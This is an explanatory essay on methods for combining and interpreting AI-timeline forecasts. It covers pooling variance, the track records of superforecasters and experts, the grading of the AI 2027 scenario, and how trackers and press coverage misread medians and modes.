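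August's forecasts seem to have erred in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues recalled in November that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that forecasts from the previous 18 months were also mostly too slow. A consistent error like this is a reason to shift a forecast earlier. If an analyst has no evidence about the direction of the error, the allowance should widen the forecast range at both ends.

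Some considerations both widen a forecast and shift its median. One commenter on the forum version of Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years. Deferring more to other experts would widen the commenter's distribution a bit and move its median later, but it would also raise the probability of very early arrival.

### How large the allowance should be

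Where past errors in similar mappings are known, they are the best guide to how much to widen the uncertainty. Naam compares time horizons derived from benchmarks with ones measured on real work, and finds that the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. At one doubling every five months, an analyst who had assumed that the two kinds of horizon were equal would have been wrong by about 25 months for OpenAI and 27 for Google.

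Most of this allowance should become a shift in the forecast, because the analyst now knows the direction and rough size of the error. The ratios differ by less than a third of a doubling, so their disagreement would add less than two months of uncertainty. But two companies are a small sample, and Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is still growing, so the allowance should be larger for future dates.

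Forecasters' revisions also indicate how wide the uncertainty should be. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one in the first few months of 2026. That is a change of 1.6 doublings, or about eight months at the same pace, so a standard deviation of two or three months for this mapping would have been too small.

If several people have forecast both milestones, the analyst can measure how much their gaps differ. The three forecasters in the earlier example gave gaps of 2, 10 and 1 years, which have a standard deviation of about 5 years. Each person is also unsure of their own answer, so the analyst adds the average of their individual variances to the variance between forecasters, as in a linear pool. If each had a standard deviation of 3 years, the total variance would be about 9 + 24 = 33, giving a standard deviation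 of 5.8 years.

Sometimes the disagreement is too large for widening to be a sensible response. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts forecasts from the XPT into an Epoch AI model that dates transformative AI largely from trends in computing power. It compares the results with what the same groups said when asked directly:

| Group | Chance of transformative AI by 2070, through the model | Chance when asked directly |
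|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 53% | 3.75% |
| Experts | 65% | 16% |

Averaging the superforecasters' two figures gives 28% but doesn't explain why the figures differ so much. The direct question defined transformative AI by explosive economic growth, so part of the difference may come from the definition. The superforecasters may also reject the model's link between computing power and transformative AI. Asking them about that link would be more useful than choosing an interval wide enough to include both answers.

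Where none of this evidence exists, the allowance is a judgment, as Halstead's was. It helps to publish the forecast with and without the allowance, so that a reader who trusts the model more than Halstead does can use the 70% figure.

### Counting the same spread twice

The variance of a linear pool already includes the differences between the forecasts' means, so adding an allowance for differing definitions counts some of the uncertainty twice.

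Suppose forecast A gives an easier milestone a mean date of 2032, and forecast B gives a harder one a mean date of 2042. Both have a standard deviation of 3 years. Separate evidence suggests that the milestones are ten years apart, with a standard deviation of 4 years. We want to date B's milestone.

| Procedure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A and B as published | 2037 | 5.8 years |
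| Pool them, then add the gap's variance | 2037 | 7.1 years |
| Shift A by the gap, then pool | 2042 | 4.1 years |

In the first row, 25 of the 34 units of variance come from the five years between each forecast and the pooled mean. That distance reflects the difference between the milestones, not uncertainty about when either will be reached. The second row adds another 16 units and leaves the forecast centred five years too early. Shifting first removes the false disagreement, so the final forecast is narrower even though it includes uncertainty about the gap.

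Single forecasts can cause the same problem. In August, Lifland gave 2070 as his 90% date for AC, which already allows for unknown mistakes in the model. An analyst who applies his forecast to another milestone should add uncertainty about the gap between the two milestones, but should not allow for those mistakes again.

Ord's forecast probably includes some uncertainty about definitions. He defines transformative AI loosely, as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A commenter objected that milestones like these are vague and may arrive at different times. Ord agreed, but replied that if he used a more precise target, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, he would then have to forecast how that event relates to the ones he cares about. An analyst who widened Ord's curve to allow for the vagueness of "transformative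 AI" would probably count that uncertainty twice.

### Whether very wide intervals are useful

Allowing honestly for uncertainty can produce very wide intervals. Ord's median is 2038, and in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, his 80% interval ran from about three years away to more than a hundred. One reader of his essay said that most people find even "between 2030 and 2040" hopelessly vague.

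Ord accepts that a policymaker might conclude from such a forecast that the forecaster has no idea when AI will arrive. He thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast, but is still better than what they would take from the median alone, which was four years away in Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve for TED-AI. Most people would hear "four years" as three to five, although Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. A narrow interval would misrepresent what Kokotajlo believed, even though it would be easier to plan around.

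The width of an interval also matters less for a particular decision. Ord considers a book that needs five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book loses at most about a fifth of its expected value. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker project, it is still the better choice. His interval is about a century wide, but this calculation uses only the probability for the next five years. The labour ministry could make the same calculation for a retraining scheme that takes five years to set up.

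A wide interval also doesn't justify picking the date one likes best. Ord compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks even a broad distribution can be too precise. He writes about AI catastrophes rather than when AI capabilities will arrive, and proposes separating the evidence for an event, the evidence against it, and ignorance. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, and could be as high as 4 in 6 if all the hidden sides have stars.

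To apply this to a milestone, suppose a mapped forecast gives 60% by some date and the analyst considers the mapping 70% reliable. Then 42% counts for arrival, 28% counts against it, and 30% remains unassigned. The probability of arrival therefore ranges from 42% to 72%, the same range that the mixture formula gives if the broad forecast can be anything from 0% to 100%. The analyst doesn't have to invent a broad forecast. But Lohn concedes that the rules for combining such judgments can give different and sometimes strange results, and that forecasters have more practice with ordinary probabilities.

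If the ministry would fund retraining at any probability above 40%, the range is enough to settle the funding decision. If its threshold is 60%, someone still has to decide how to treat the unassigned 30%.

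## Testing a combined forecast and reading it correctly

People usually test a forecast by checking whether the event happened, but a merged forecast may not refer to any single event. In the earlier example, forecasts of 90% for an easier milestone and 20% for a harder one were pooled to 55%. If the easier milestone arrives on time and the harder one doesn't, the two original forecasts get excellent Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.04. The merged 55% scores 0.20 against the easier milestone and 0.30 against the harder one, and we have no way to tell which score is the right one.

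An analyst can still score the parts of a combined forecast. Because most of the milestones are years away, Sarma and colleagues recommend running tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, then using each type of forecaster's track record to weight longer-range forecasts. A few such records now exist.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so this was an unusually bullish group. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected, so 1 is a perfect forecast and anything higher means progress was faster than expected.

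| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
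| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate, partly because many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. The match on RE-Bench is a little lucky, since the result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. The ratio for SWE-bench Verified improves to 0.8 if one starts from 55%, the score the survey showed its earliest respondents.

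The revenue forecast was much further off. The survey's starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But the outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

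The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category, which can happen even when a question is short-range and precisely defined.

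### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

The AI Digest survey covers only one kind of forecaster. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and experts the same questions in 2022, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

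| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' predictions were much slower. An earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins from 2021 to 2023, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

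Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports, though, that the XPT's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The climate questions help explain why. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, experts by more than superforecasters. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Different experts answered in each field, but the AI experts' better scores may still be partly due to a general tendency among experts to be optimistic about their own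 subject.

The same tournament offers some direct evidence for combining forecasts. The median of the participants' answers was more accurate than a typical individual's answers by roughly one standard deviation. This large gain came from combining answers to identically worded questions. But the medians didn't clearly beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. In an older analysis, Metaculus found that its AI forecasts did beat naive baselines, so the comparison depends a lot on the questions and the baseline.

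Todd reviewed forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026, including those of company leaders. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Todd also checked his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours on METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looks about right.

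The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The same survey produced the HLMI median of 2042, so its respondents expected AI to do every human job task twelve years before it solved such a problem. The two forecasts can be consistent, because human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either. But an analyst who uses the HLMI figure should know that, if the September solution holds up, the same respondents' median forecast for this question was about 28 years too late.

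Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. His review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include, but its results fit the other two records. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress somewhat and revenue a lot, and they were either right about the effects outside the AI industry or overestimated them.

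### Whether a track record justifies a weight

One way to turn a record into weights is to multiply each group's old weight by the probability it gave to what happened, as in the logic tree. Start the XPT groups at 50% each. If the four AI results count as independent, the ratio of experts' to superforecasters' probabilities is

(21.4 × 25 × 43.5 × 8.6) / (9.3 × 7.2 × 20.1 × 2.3) ≈ 65,

which gives experts 98% of the weight. But the four results aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all of them. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is about 24.6 / 9.7 = 2.5, and the experts get 72%. The truth is probably much closer to 72%. The same problem affects Todd's ranking, since anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look good after 18 months of fast progress.

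It is also unclear how well accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, respondents' accuracy on the 2025 questions was almost unrelated to their forecast dates for HLMI. Past accuracy on benchmarks is therefore a decent basis for weighting people's next benchmark forecasts, but a weak one for weighting their HLMI dates.

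Past forecasting accuracy is no reason to weight one definition over another. Superforecasters' errors on MATH don't make the Automated Coder (AC) a better target than HLMI. Good forecasts of a measure also don't show that the measure tracks the target. The AI Digest's respondents predicted RE-Bench almost exactly, but its tasks are tidy and come with quick feedback, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can automate research. Forecasters predicted revenue badly, yet it could still be a good guide to AC.

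### Grading a scenario with unlike measures

Combining the results of forecasts raises the same difficulties as combining the forecasts themselves. The seven ratios in the AI Digest table average 1.16, so AI moved a bit faster than the forecasters expected. Leaving out the question about public concern raises the average to 1.34. A simple success rate also depends on how partial hits are counted. State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own past predictions, which is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

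The *AI 2027* team has done the most elaborate grading of this kind. They give each quantitative prediction a pace, where 100% means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario has the leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months. Dividing two months by six gives a pace of about one-third.

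In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace at about 65%, using data up to the end of 2025. Other ways of averaging the same data gave different answers. An overall pace can also be turned into a date for AC. The authors' formula counts 1.75 years from publication to AC in the scenario, then divides by the pace:

AC date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace.

| How the February grades are averaged | Pace | AC date by the formula |
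|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 |
| By category, highest result | 66% | November 2027 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

Changing only how the predictions are averaged moves the AC date by eleven months. This happens because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. Suppose those seven all ran at 100% of the predicted pace and the other eight averaged 53%. The mean of all 15 would be 75%. If computing power were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 53%, the mean would be about 62%. The authors prefer categories because they are mainly unsure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not how much of it there will be. That is reasonable for dating AC, though someone forecasting electricity demand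 might choose differently.

The grade for time horizon depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a typical *AI 2027*-speed run of the April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve on the originally shared graph, which contained an error. The 104% figure is a fairer test of the model, while the 66% figure better tests what readers saw.

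AI software R&D uplift, which measures how much AI speeds up all of AI software research and not only the coding, got a very low grade, mainly because the starting estimate had been lowered. The scenario predates METR's study showing that AI tools slowed programmers down in early 2025. AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. Uplift therefore scored badly even though the group thought it had risen a good deal during the year. One of its members also corrected Second Thoughts' reading of the grades. The 17% for R&D uplift refers to its pace, not its level, and the 80% for revenue is an average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which was behind.

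#### What changed by August

By August 2026 the overall pace was 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they were averaged. Part of the rise came from new data, but AI Futures Project had also changed the list of predictions. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing-power predictions for late 2025, left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because it lacked data, and graded public and internal R&D uplift separately.

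Some of these changes raise the average and others probably lower it. Progress had fallen far behind one of the benchmark predictions. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%, so dropping that prediction raises the average. The predictions about computing power had mostly been on pace, so dropping them may lower it. Measuring how much AI itself sped up between February and August would require grading both periods with the same list of predictions.

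The scenario's worst prediction in August was about public attention to AI, at least on the survey question its authors had chosen. That prediction belongs in a grade of the whole scenario, but it is harder to justify including it in a pace used to estimate the date of AC, because AI progress doesn't slow when fewer people worry about AI.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check in autumn 2025, found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario. The scenario had been published six months earlier, so this was a pace of roughly 83%, well above the 65% that the scenario's authors reported a few months later. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. These assessments used different measures, so it would be a mistake to plot them as a trend from 83% to 65% to over 100%.

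The single figure is also easy to misread. The February grade includes company valuations and computing power, but Observer (2026) described it as progress toward AGI at two-thirds of the expected pace. Observer also said the authors had moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032, but those dates look like the authors' medians for full coding automation, which were 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

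### When the average moves and nobody has changed their mind

A combined forecast that someone updates regularly can change because the forecasters learned something, or because its ingredients changed. Suppose a tracker averages two questions, one with a median of 2030 and one with a median of 2045. The average is 2037.5. None of the forecasters in the next table changes their answer:

| What happens | New average | Change |
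|---|---|---|
| The later question closes | 2030 | 7.5 years earlier |
| The tracker adds a question with a median of 2060 | 2045 | 7.5 years later |
| The weight on the earlier question rises from 50% to 70% | 2034.5 | 3 years earlier |
| The earlier milestone arrives, so its question closes | 2045 | 7.5 years later |

The most perverse result is in the last row, where the tracker's date for "AGI" jumps later just after AI reaches a milestone, perhaps sooner than expected. This can happen to any dashboard that averages open questions with different definitions, because the easiest questions tend to resolve first and drop out of the average.

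Comparing only the sources present at both dates separates changes in the forecasts from changes in which sources are included. Suppose the medians for two questions move from 2030 to 2029 and from 2045 to 2043, while a new question enters with a median of 2060. The published average moves from 2037.5 to 2044, an apparent delay of 6.5 years. But the two original questions moved 1.5 years earlier on average, and adding the new question moved the average 8 years later. A tracker that publishes both the overall change and the change for the original questions lets readers see this.

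#### Charts of one person's forecasts

A similar problem can arise with a single forecaster's record. AI Futures Project has charted its members' "AGI" medians back to 2018, and the points for Kokotajlo come from several questions. They include early figures for human-machine parity and HLMI, a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, a date for automating 99% of fully remote jobs, and a date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In 2020 his line drops from 2050 to 2030. But the 2050 figure is the rough conversion of an HLMI forecast described earlier, and the 2030 figure is for the point of no return, which could come before AGI. Kokotajlo clearly did come to expect advanced AI sooner, since his later medians stayed between 2027 and 2030 under various definitions, but the chart can't show how much of the twenty-year drop was a change of mind.

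In 2020, Lifland's median for Metaculus's weak AGI question was 2041. In 2021, his median for transformative AI was about 2060. He left the 2041 figure off the chart because his date for AGI would probably have been later. Including it would have made his timeline appear to lengthen by about 19 years within about a year.

FutureSearch's chart matches the definitions of its fifteen forecasters only loosely, but it gives each forecaster a separate marker, so adding or removing one doesn't move the others. FutureSearch also rounds the date of each forecast to one of four, so a forecast made in January 2026 can appear under "late 2025". Many of these forecasters moved their predictions later during 2025 and earlier from January to April 2026, so rounding by even a few weeks can obscure when they changed direction.

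Revising a test can change a forecast. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. AI Futures Project attributes that cut partly to METR's revised task suite, which showed a faster trend than the original. New models had also kept up the fast trend, so the change wasn't only an artefact of the revision, but the revision would have shifted the forecast even without them.

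### The most likely year and the median

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the people behind *AI 2027* had postponed their predictions by years. The forecasters had indeed moved later, but much of the coverage compared two different statistics. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Here is an invented forecast of when a milestone will arrive:

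| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in that year | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 37% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of it | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 63% | |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is mid-2029. A reporter who quotes the mode one year and the median the next will report a two-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed. The two usually differ in AI forecasts because the distributions have long tails toward later dates. The mode is especially unhelpful for a linear pool, where it tends to fall where the most confident forecaster has concentrated their probability.

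*AI 2027* described roughly its authors' most likely course of events. According to AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the year in that scenario with the output of the group's new model at median parameters. That output is a different statistic, produced by setting every input to its median and running the model once. It can differ from the median of many simulations, for the same reason that the sum of medians can differ from the median of the sum. The newspapers also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the parameters on the website were Lifland's.

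The error spread beyond the English-language press. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of the Guardian's article, mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate but still compared it with the early 2030s for autonomous coding. In Japan, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) described a delay of about four years, from 2027 to May 2031.

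Comparing medians for the same milestone gives a different picture:

| Forecaster | AGI median, April 2025 | AGI median, January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The delays are calculated by treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project's chart does. The press was right that the forecasts had moved later, and its figure of four years happens to be close to Lifland's actual change, but it overstates Kokotajlo's by more than half. The forecasters accept some of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode very prominently.

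### A checklist for readers

thezvi heads a passage on AI timelines with the question "Time Until What?", which is a good place to start with any combined forecast. A reader can then check six things:

1. The target. Look for one event that would settle the forecast, and for any conditions attached to it. If there is no such event, the number summarises opinions about several.
2. The definitions included. Read the wording of each source question, since "AGI" in a chart title may cover anything from a Turing test to the automation of every job.
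3. The weights. Find out who chose them and whether they measure trust in a forecaster, belief in a proxy, or nothing in particular. Equal weights are a choice too.
4. Shared inputs. Sources that use the same data, model or people will tend to agree even when they are wrong.
5. The result for each definition alone. If the Automated Coder gives 2029 and HLMI gives 2042, those two dates are more useful than anything between them.
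6. The result with each source removed. Suppose three forecasts have medians of 2030, 2034 and 2056, which average 2040. Without the first the average is 2045, without the second 2043, and without the third 2032. The third source moves the average the most, so the reader should check whether its author is more sceptical than the others or was answering a harder question.
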